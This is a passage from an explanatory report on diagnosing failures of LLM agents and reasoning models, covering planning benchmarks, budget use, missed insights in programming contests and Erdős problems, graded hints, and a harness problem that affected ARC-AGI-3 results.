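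Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones hurt whole plans more than next steps. The share of GPT-5's whole plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while the share of correct next steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. A whole plan contains more choices of tool, and one wrong choice can spoil every step that depends on it.

To test whether better plans lead to better results, the researchers had three models write plans for tasks in two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, the model that wrote it revised it, and the same software carried out both versions. On τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, the revisions raised the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Results improved for all three models in both environments, so plan quality matters. But the small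 gain in reward suggests that some plans with reported faults had worked anyway, or that the agent failed to carry out some of the good ones.

Formal planning problems allow a stricter check. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before an agent can perform it. For example, a driver can't deliver a parcel that is not on the van. A program can go through a plan and find every action whose preconditions don't hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models this way on problems that take 2 to 30 actions. The agents usually failed to reach the goal, and their most frequent failure was ignoring preconditions. The most expensive prompting strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper recommends software that blocks impossible actions.

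### Wrong calculation or wrong plan?

*PlanningBench* contains 467 problems on subjects such as timetables, staff shifts and travel routes. Each prompt contains all the necessary information, and a judge model checks each answer against a list of requirements. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 met 92.35% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 63.17% of the problems, so many of the failed plans were nearly right.

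The broad label for wrong calculations and assignments covers 60.9–83.5% of classified failures, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it covers 65.5%, while omitted constraints account for another 15.1% and losing track of a changing solution for 11.3%.

A low score on a planning test may often come from something other than bad planning. Suppose the delivery assistant chooses an order of stops that works, but then adds 35 minutes to 11:40 and tells the next customer to expect the van at 12:05 instead of 12:15. The answer fails a check on arrival times even though the order of stops is sound.

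On the opposite reading, a wrong assignment is a bad plan. If the assistant schedules the pharmacy for two o'clock when it stops accepting parcels at noon, the assistant has put the stops in a bad order. The solution to a scheduling problem consists only of assignments, so a model that gets them wrong has planned badly. The error category explicitly includes scheduling and allocation mistakes, which supports this reading.

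The published percentages combine calculation errors with bad assignments, so they don't show how many failures come from each. A program could separate many of the cases by keeping the model's assignments and recalculating all the times and totals. If the corrected schedule meets every requirement, the model only miscalculated. If it still breaks a requirement, at least one assignment is bad.

Even a bad assignment can begin with a miscalculation. The assistant might put the pharmacy fourth because it wrongly calculated that the van would get there by 11:50. An analyst has to check whether the wrong time appears in the reasoning trace before the assistant chose the order. The analyst can then correct the time and have the assistant plan again to see whether it chooses a better order.

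A training experiment in the same paper gives some indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning on 300 PlanningBench training problems raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of complete solutions on TravelPlanner, a separate planning test, from 28.85% to 46.86%. But the model's score on Collie, a test of following complex instructions, also rose, from 38.33% to 53.17%. The model may have become better at satisfying many requirements at once, a skill that helps on planning tests but is not specific to planning.

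### Using time badly and sticking to a failing approach

Some planning failures become visible only during a run, when an agent continues with an approach that isn't working. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a shared budget between problems, describes one such run. DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions to solve as many of six programming problems as it could. It noted the limit and began with Problem C.

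The agent spent its first five actions writing and rewriting a program, and the next three fixing errors in creating and compiling the file. The ninth produced a program that compiled, and the tenth tested it on a sample. The solution was wrong, and the agent had not started on the other five problems, so it scored 0 out of 6. With the right choice of problems, it could have solved four in eight actions. No agent could be sure of matching that, because the choice relies on knowing afterwards which problems the model could solve and how many actions each would take. But several failed attempts were a reason to try another problem, and the agent never reconsidered its choice, although each repair was a sensible response to the latest error.

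Agents are also slow to notice that they will run out of budget. In *BAGEN* (2026), models playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had to predict whether they could still finish. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

An agent can also use too little of its budget. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), an agent had 12 hours of processor time to train a model and planned 10 hours of experiments. The experiments took less than 5 hours, and the agent did not schedule more. More than 7 hours went unused, only 2 of which the plan had left free.

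A broken tool gives the agent a clearer signal to change course. *Agent Planning Benchmark* replaced a tool's result with an error message in 300 cases and made a substitute tool available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44.3% and tried the broken tool again in 24.3%. The substitute was the better choice here, though retrying can be reasonable when a fault might be temporary.

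Sometimes no plan can work, and the agent should decline. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% of tasks that required a tool the researchers had removed.

The effects of not revising a plan can take months to appear, as in the simulated companies of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026). GPT-5.4 analysed its company's situation only at the start, relied on increasingly outdated figures for 27 months, then stopped managing the company until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made forecasts throughout, but it had started from an optimistic plan without checking the company's records. It did not act on the information it had, and put off raising money until almost no cash was left.

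*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, describes a smaller lapse. On day 10, a Gemini assistant noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it, but the contact was unavailable. It never asked again, although the people concerned were available by day 15 and the deadline was not until day 22. Across six systems, failing to take or adjust an available action accounted for 21.3% of the problems identified in 2,096 unsuccessful cases.

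### When replanning helps

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a study of how often agents need to replan on well-defined tasks with data tools. Agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used only a third to a half as many tokens. The survey suggests that frequent replanning is more useful when the environment is unpredictable, but notes that nobody has cleanly tested this.

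Revision can also make a good decision worse. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the open model InternVL3.5-241B reviewed its own plans using the six error categories as a guide. The share of correct whole plans rose from 22.0% to 51.3%, but the share of correct next steps fell from 79.3% to 72.0%. Criticism from another model helped more, raising these shares to 60.0% and 81.3%.

Better models may not be better at correcting themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest of the three models corrected 16.7%. The strongest model made far fewer errors to begin with, and those may have been harder to fix.

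The survey also covers Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of unproductive behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was, so running out of space for earlier information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

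### Why checking each step is not enough

A checker can approve every step of a bad plan. Suppose a van has three deliveries along one straight road and must be back at the depot within 110 minutes. One customer is 10 minutes east of the depot, another 12 minutes west and the third 40 minutes east. The assistant always chooses the nearest remaining customer:

- It drives 10 minutes to the nearer eastern customer.
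- The western customer is now 22 minutes away and the far eastern one 30, so it goes west.
- It drives 52 minutes to the far eastern customer, then 40 minutes back to the depot.

The round takes 124 minutes. Every driving time and address is right, and every choice follows the rule of going to the nearest customer. Starting with the western customer takes 12 + 22 + 30 + 40 = 104 minutes, which meets the limit. The first drive is longer, but the van doesn't have to cross the depot again later.

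*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes step-by-step reasoning in language models as a greedy policy of this kind, which picks whatever looks best at the moment. To detect the fault, a checker has to compare the plan's total with that of another order. Three stops have only six possible orders, but twelve have 479,001,600, so a checker for the full delivery round needs a good search method. If the search finds an order that works, the assistant's bad plan was avoidable. If it finds none, the problem may be unsolvable or the search may have missed the solution.

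### Swapping the plan or the executor

A failed run doesn't show whether the planning or the execution went wrong. An analyst can find out by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

| Plan | Carried out by | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The model | A fault in planning, execution or both |
| The model's own | A reliable program | A fault in the plan |
| A plan known to work | The model | A fault in execution |

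For the delivery round, the program would simulate the assistant's route with the true driving times and opening hours. If the van arrives late in the simulation, the route is bad. In a separate run, the assistant would receive a workable order of stops and write the schedule and messages itself. If it still sends the van to the wrong address, its execution is faulty. A model can fail both tests, because it may plan badly and also carry out good plans badly.

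*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave web agents plans written by people. The agents completed 38.5% of the plans and reached the final goal in 36.4% of tasks, so most of the failures can't be due to a bad overall plan. In 10.4% of the failures, an agent repeated the same action more than three times, and 34% of actions didn't change the page.

These agents still had to do some planning, because the human plans listed subgoals and the agents had to work out which buttons and links would achieve them. In the running-sum task, by contrast, the plan specified every step. What counts as execution therefore depends on how detailed the supplied plan is, so results from tests with different levels of detail aren't directly comparable. An analyst can supply the plan first as subgoals and then as individual actions. If the agent fails with the subgoals but succeeds with the actions, it had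 trouble breaking the subgoals into steps.

To measure how much poor planning lowers a model's success rate, researchers need to test the model on the same tasks with its own plans and with supplied ones. If an agent succeeded in 20% of tasks with its own plans and 36% with supplied plans, better planning would raise its success rate by about 16 percentage points at its current level of execution. The same plans might raise it much more if the agent executed them more reliably.

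A supplied plan can also reveal facts and ideas, such as the bridge's true weight limit or the shared building in Corn Street. An analyst can control for this by giving the model those facts and ideas in both runs but the order of steps in only one.

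## Missed insights: when the needed idea never appears

In the last version of the delivery example, the assistant never noticed that two customers shared a building. It reported that it had found no order of stops that served everyone. Nothing it wrote was false. The difference between such a failure and a mistake is easier to see in a well-known puzzle.

Suppose you cut two opposite corner squares off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? There are far too many arrangements to try by hand. The idea that settles the question is to look at the colours. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

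Suppose two models fail at this puzzle. The first misses the insight about colours. It tries forty arrangements, describes each correctly and reports that it can't decide. The second thinks of the colours but makes a mistake in using them. It writes that opposite corners have different colours, counts 31 squares of each and concludes that the dominoes fit. Both models score zero, but a hint about colours would help only the first.

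A model with a code interpreter may not need the idea, because it can write a program to search an ordinary chessboard systematically. So whether a problem needs an insight depends partly on the tools and time available.

### Idea errors and implementation errors in programming contests

In a programming contest, each contestant writes a program that must give the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. A program can fail because the method is wrong or because the code doesn't carry out the method. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, collected 584 contest problems as they appeared, before anyone had published solutions that a model could have learned. A team of medallists from international contests then labelled each problem by what makes it difficult:

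- Knowledge-heavy problems are much easier for someone who already knows the right technique, and the remaining work is mostly careful coding.
- Logic-heavy problems need a long derivation, but each step is fairly natural.
- Observation-heavy problems depend on a short insight, after which the program is brief.

One problem that depends on an observation is a game on a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. On each turn, Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue, and whoever can't move loses. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, only the stretches of alternating colours matter, and a program can calculate a value for each stretch from the values of shorter ones. This is too slow for long stretches, but printing the first few hundred values shows that they eventually repeat every 34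 lengths, so the program only has to calculate the short ones. The solution then fits in about twenty lines.

To find out why programs fail, the medallists examined 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini, an OpenAI model of early 2025, and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. They classified the root cause of each failure as an error in either the idea or the implementation. The model made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the code. It also made more false observations about the problems. Only the humans made mistakes in setting initial values or formatting input and output.

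The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A contestant who has no idea how to solve a problem often submits nothing, while the model submitted a program every time, so the human sample would contain few cases where a person failed to find the idea.

Idea errors are also a broader category than missed insights. Zheng and colleagues report that models often justified their wrong algorithms with confident but incorrect arguments. A medallist can point to the false step in such an argument, so some of these failures are logic errors. Others may be both logic errors and missed insights, if the model never found the right idea and used a false argument to justify a wrong one.

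### Results by type of problem

Zheng and colleagues compared types of problem using Elo ratings, which take difficulty into account. A contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and about a 9% chance if the problem is rated 400 points higher. Correcting for difficulty matters because o4-mini-high, the best model in the test, solved 75% of the problems on one simple technique and only 37% on a harder one, but its rating was 1923 on the first and 2495 on the second.

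Overall, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2116, in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Models did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. Most of them rated below 1500 on game theory and several other observation-heavy types. Training models to reason also helped less on those problems. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rated nearly 1,400 points higher than DeepSeek V3 at combinatorics, but its gain in game theory was among its smallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse at game theory with reasoning than without it.

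No model solved any problem rated above 3000, the hardest tier. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a lack of novel insight. However, the rating formula gives a contestant rated 2116 only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and less for anything harder. A score of zero is about what the overall rating predicts, so it isn't separate evidence of a barrier.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported more favourable results for the same generation of models. It found that o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the medal thresholds of past international contests. But solutions to those contests are public, and some may have been in the training data.

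These results are all out of date. Progress since then is easiest to follow in mathematics, where models have gone from failing a contest problem to settling questions that no mathematician had answered.

### Problem 6 and the perfect scores of 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, while five students got full marks, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Both systems failed Problem 6.

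The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. The tiles may have different sizes but can't overlap. An obvious arrangement leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered and takes 4,048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, this arrangement takes six tiles, but the grid can be covered with five if different squares are left uncovered. In the table below, each letter is one tile.

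| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | gap | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | E | E | gap |
| Row 3 | gap | E | E | C |
| Row 4 | D | D | gap | C |

The same pattern works on the large grid, because 2025 is 45 × 45. It uses 1,936 tiles in the interior and 176 along the edges, or 2,112 in all. A full solution also has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer.

A solver who never thinks of moving the gaps off the diagonal may answer 4,048. Any proof that 4,048 is the minimum must contain an invalid step, so a missed insight can lead to a logic error that a checker could find. The scores don't show what went wrong for either company's system.

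A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, each claimed a perfect score on the 2026 problems. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded the solutions and that the rules prohibited human help. Seven of the 666 students scored full marks. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. His evidence is weaker because AI agents based on Claude graded the solutions, according to Jurnalul.

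Models can therefore find ideas at the level of an olympiad's hardest problems. It is harder to test whether the 2026 systems would have found the tiling pattern of Problem 6, because the problem's solution has been public since 2025 and is probably in their training data.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems avoid this difficulty, since there is no complete solution to learn. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

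A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved five across all attempts. The table shows how often it succeeded on each.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
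| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Possible growth rates for the number of links in a network | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest number is 8/16 of 2⁴ in the first set and 7/16 in the second. Mathematicians had lowered this fraction to about 0.22 for large sets. Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false. Astra also did this in the benchmark run, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which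 was over budget.

A model may fail on this benchmark without missing the insight, because it can find the right argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example of how long such a translation can be. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about points at equal distances, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page proof could simply cite. Separating the two causes of failure would require reading the records of the failed attempts to see whether the model found the argument.

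By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to its results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That means 12 of the 63 problems Astra had failed to solve were solved within about two months. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) also describes work with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

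### What repeated attempts can show

An idea may occur to a model in one attempt and not in another. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model produces the needed idea in 1% of attempts. The chance that 100 attempts all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A researcher who saw 100 attempts fail could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the model can't produce the idea.

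A hundred failures make a high success rate unlikely. If the model had a 3% chance of success on each attempt, a run of 100 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. But if the chance were 0.1%, it would happen about 90% of the time. No finite number of failures can distinguish a very small chance from zero, though a single correct solution shows that the model can succeed.

The Erdős results show how little a few failures prove. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, or about three each. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If its true success rate on another problem were also one in three, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore have been able to solve some of the 56 in September.

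A model can solve problems on a second attempt that it missed on the first. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. The runs used different software, which may account for some of the variation.

The formula applies to a single problem and can be badly wrong when used with an average success rate over many problems. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported success rates of 1–2% in a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, with the successes clustered among easier problems. Those rates don't imply that 100 attempts at each problem would solve most of them. In the extreme case, where a model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at every problem still solve only 1% of them.

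Repeated runs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, suggested that the models of 2025 had a limit of this sort. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined 127 runs by various models and found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. Epoch AI expected the share to level off below 70% with more runs. This forecast is about the total number of problems solved, so it can't establish that any particular unsolved problem was impossible for the models.

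A pass@k score also requires a record of the failures. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten open problems, it acknowledged that other attempts had failed but didn't say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained more generally that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The result, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as "a numerator without a denominator", is a count of successes without the total number of attempts.

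Finally, a model that succeeds in one of many attempts may have guessed. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, ten attempts raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334. Game theory was among the problem types that gained most, and Zheng and colleagues explain that a model can often solve such problems by guessing the conclusion. A correct guess passes the hidden tests even if the model has no reason to believe it. A Lean proof is better evidence because the model has to justify the conclusion. Repeated attempts help a user only if something, such as Lean or a set of tests, can identify the one that worked.

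### Graded hints

Checking for false statements won't reveal the failure of the model that tried forty arrangements of dominoes. The failure shows only when someone supplies part of the missing idea and the model then succeeds. Graded hints supply that idea in steps, from vague to specific.

| Added to the chessboard problem | What success at this point suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in several new runs | The model can find the idea, but doesn't do so reliably |
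| "A short argument settles this." | It stopped too early, or relied too long on trial and error |
| "Look for something that every domino has in common." | It needed a direction and could find the colours itself |
| "Consider the colours of the squares." | It lacked the idea and could do the rest |
| "Every domino covers one black and one white square." | It had trouble turning the idea into an argument |

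If the model fails even with the last hint, the main fault is probably in execution. The model that got the corner colours wrong would fail in this way.

As in the tests for attention failures, the analyst should run each version several times and include a control. Here the control is a true but useless hint, such as "a chessboard has eight rows", because any extra sentence might prompt the model to think for longer. If the model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs without a hint, 3 with the useless hint and 17 with the hint about colours, it was missing the idea about colours. It wasn't missing that idea if the useless hint works just as well.

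Only someone who knows the idea can write the hints, so for an open problem the analyst has to wait until it is solved. The 12 Erdős problems solved since September would make a good test. A researcher could give the same version of Astra the central idea of each new solution and see whether it completes the proof. If it does, it probably lacked the idea before. If it doesn't, the argument or the translation into Lean was also beyond its budget.

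A problem may also have more than one solution. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A hint towards one argument may distract a model from another that it would have found on its own. A failed hint shows only that the model didn't succeed by that route.

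### When a hint supplies more than an idea

A hint may contain a fact that the model lacks. In one knowledge-heavy problem in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a program must find where a short string of zeros and ones fits into a long one with the fewest changes. The efficient solution counts the mismatches at every position at once with the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for processing signals. The hint "use a Fourier transform" would give an idea to a solver who knows the technique, but new information to one who doesn't.

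When a hint lets a model solve a problem, an analyst can check whether the hint supplied missing knowledge by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to explain the technique and use it on a textbook exercise. If the model can do both, it already had the knowledge but failed to apply it, which is close to the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured. The boundary isn't sharp, because many new ideas consist of noticing that a familiar technique fits an unfamiliar problem.

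A hint may also supply a plan. For the game with red and blue cells, an analyst could write "calculate the values for short rows and look for a pattern". This gives the model a way to discover that the values repeat, but doesn't reveal that they do. If the model then succeeds, it originally failed partly because it planned poorly and didn't explore small cases. The harness may also contribute to the failure. Zheng and colleagues note that o4-mini-high can discover such patterns by itself when it can run code, which their main test didn't allow. An analyst can give the plan in one run and reveal the repetition in another, or combine hints with other interventions.

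Even saying that a problem has a solution can help. After Astra's ten results, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had solved one of the same problems in their ordinary chat interfaces. He argues that often the only barrier was that nobody had asked a model the right question. Astra's results showed users which problems to try. If he is right, some apparent failures of insight were not the model's, because nobody had given it the problem.

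When a person guides a model to a solution, it is hard to tell whose insight it was. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians have not yet formally accepted the proof. PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math’s Most Infamous Unsolved Problem* reports that Alpöge guided Claude towards combining two mathematical ideas and said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The suggestion to combine them may have been the decisive hint. Fresh runs without that hint would help show how much Claude depended on it.

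### Insight or recall

A correct solution may come from memory. The chessboard puzzle appears in many books and websites, so a model that mentions colours has probably read the answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* explains that the model had in fact found an existing solution through a literature search. Finding it was useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can find a new idea. An old problem isn't necessarily hard, either. Tao points out that many of the easier Erdős problems stayed open for decades because nobody had seriously tried them.

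Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website with separate categories for results that were already known and for solutions to incorrectly stated problems. The site reported 2,616 solved problems within days of its launch in November 2026.

A model can't have memorised a complete solution to an open problem, but solving one doesn't always require a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts need time to tell whether a solution does more than that. Some solutions do seem to contain a significant new idea. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes with a technique based on Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's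 GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao said that the work revealed a connection nobody had described before, and another commentator called it a creative step that mathematicians had overlooked for years. The technique was already well known, and the new idea was to apply it to this problem.

An analyst can change a detail of a familiar puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the chessboard is missing two corners at the same end instead of two opposite corners. These corners have different colours, so 31 squares of each colour remain. The dominoes now fit, with three in the shortened row and four in each of the other seven. If a model still answers "impossible", it has recited the famous solution. But it may reach the right answer just by trying to place the dominoes, so the analyst also needs a new problem whose solution again depends on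 colour, such as an unfamiliar board with more black squares than white.

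## A disputed diagnosis: why models failed the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. In May 2026 its makers studied records of failed runs and traced the failures to the models' reasoning. In July OpenAI reported that the test software had been discarding its model's reasoning after every move.

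### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and the game returns the new grid. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

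The foundation published 25 of the 135 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level.

The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people:

level score = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a fairly efficient human player took. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human.

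Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. If a model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the human on level 2 and completes no other levels, its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

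### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models on the public games, along with their reasoning traces. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the traces with the strategy and identify where the model went wrong. The staff then looked for patterns across games and models and checked the findings by hand.

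They found three patterns, which they describe as follows:

- **Correct observation, wrong picture of the game.** In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target image. By step 4 Opus had noticed that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a way of reproducing the target.
- **False analogy.** GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout, and spent actions on testing that idea.
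- **A win without understanding.** Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that this worked. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize also observed that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

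This contrast may partly reflect differences in how the two sets of traces were collected. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game more explicitly. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may mention more possibilities than it otherwise would. The article also calls the first pattern the most common but gives no counts for any of the patterns.

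The press took the analysis as evidence about reasoning in general. In *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Decoder expected it to strengthen the case of critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding.

### Where the patterns fall among the five kinds

The three patterns describe how a run went wrong, and each could result from more than one of the five kinds of failure.

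| Pattern | Most likely kind | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct observation, wrong picture of the game | Missed insight | Attention failure, if the model overlooked the target image; planning failure, if it stopped experimenting too early |
| False analogy | Planning failure | Logic error, if the model concluded that similar looks meant similar rules |
| A win without understanding | Logic error | Attention failure, if the model misread what the click did; planning failure, if it never reconsidered |

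In cd82, Opus had both observations but lacked the idea that connects them, like the delivery assistant that never noticed the shared building. Giving Opus a hint to turn the bucket before dipping it would test this explanation.

The Breakout analogy draws on stored knowledge, but GPT-5.5's knowledge of Breakout may have been accurate. In the passage that The Decoder quotes, it wrote only that the game "could be more like 'Breakout'", which is a guess and not a factual error. Its mistake was using so many actions on the guess, unless it also inferred the rules from the resemblance.

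In ka59, Opus seems to have reasoned that its theory was right because the theory predicted a win and Opus won. This is the same invalid inference as concluding that a refrigerated parcel must be for the pharmacy. However, the inference may never appear in the trace, and an analyst may have to guess at it from what the model did on the next level.

### What the test software discarded

ARC Prize deliberately gave models as little help as possible. It told them in the prompt that they were playing a game and should try to win, and that their entire reply would be carried to the next turn. For models that reason privately before replying, most of their thinking was not carried over because it was not part of the reply.

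OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems in runs by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit within that limit.

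OpenAI then ran the games through its own developer interface with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised older parts of the conversation when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says the model used fewer tokens because it no longer had to work out the game afresh before each action.

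OpenAI's video compares the two set-ups on one game, which is cd82 according to the page's link, the paint game from ARC Prize's analysis. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. No frontier model on the official leaderboard at the time had got past the first level. So in at least one run, when the software kept its reasoning and history, GPT-5.6 Sol found the idea that Opus 4.7 had missed.

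### How lost memory can look like poor reasoning

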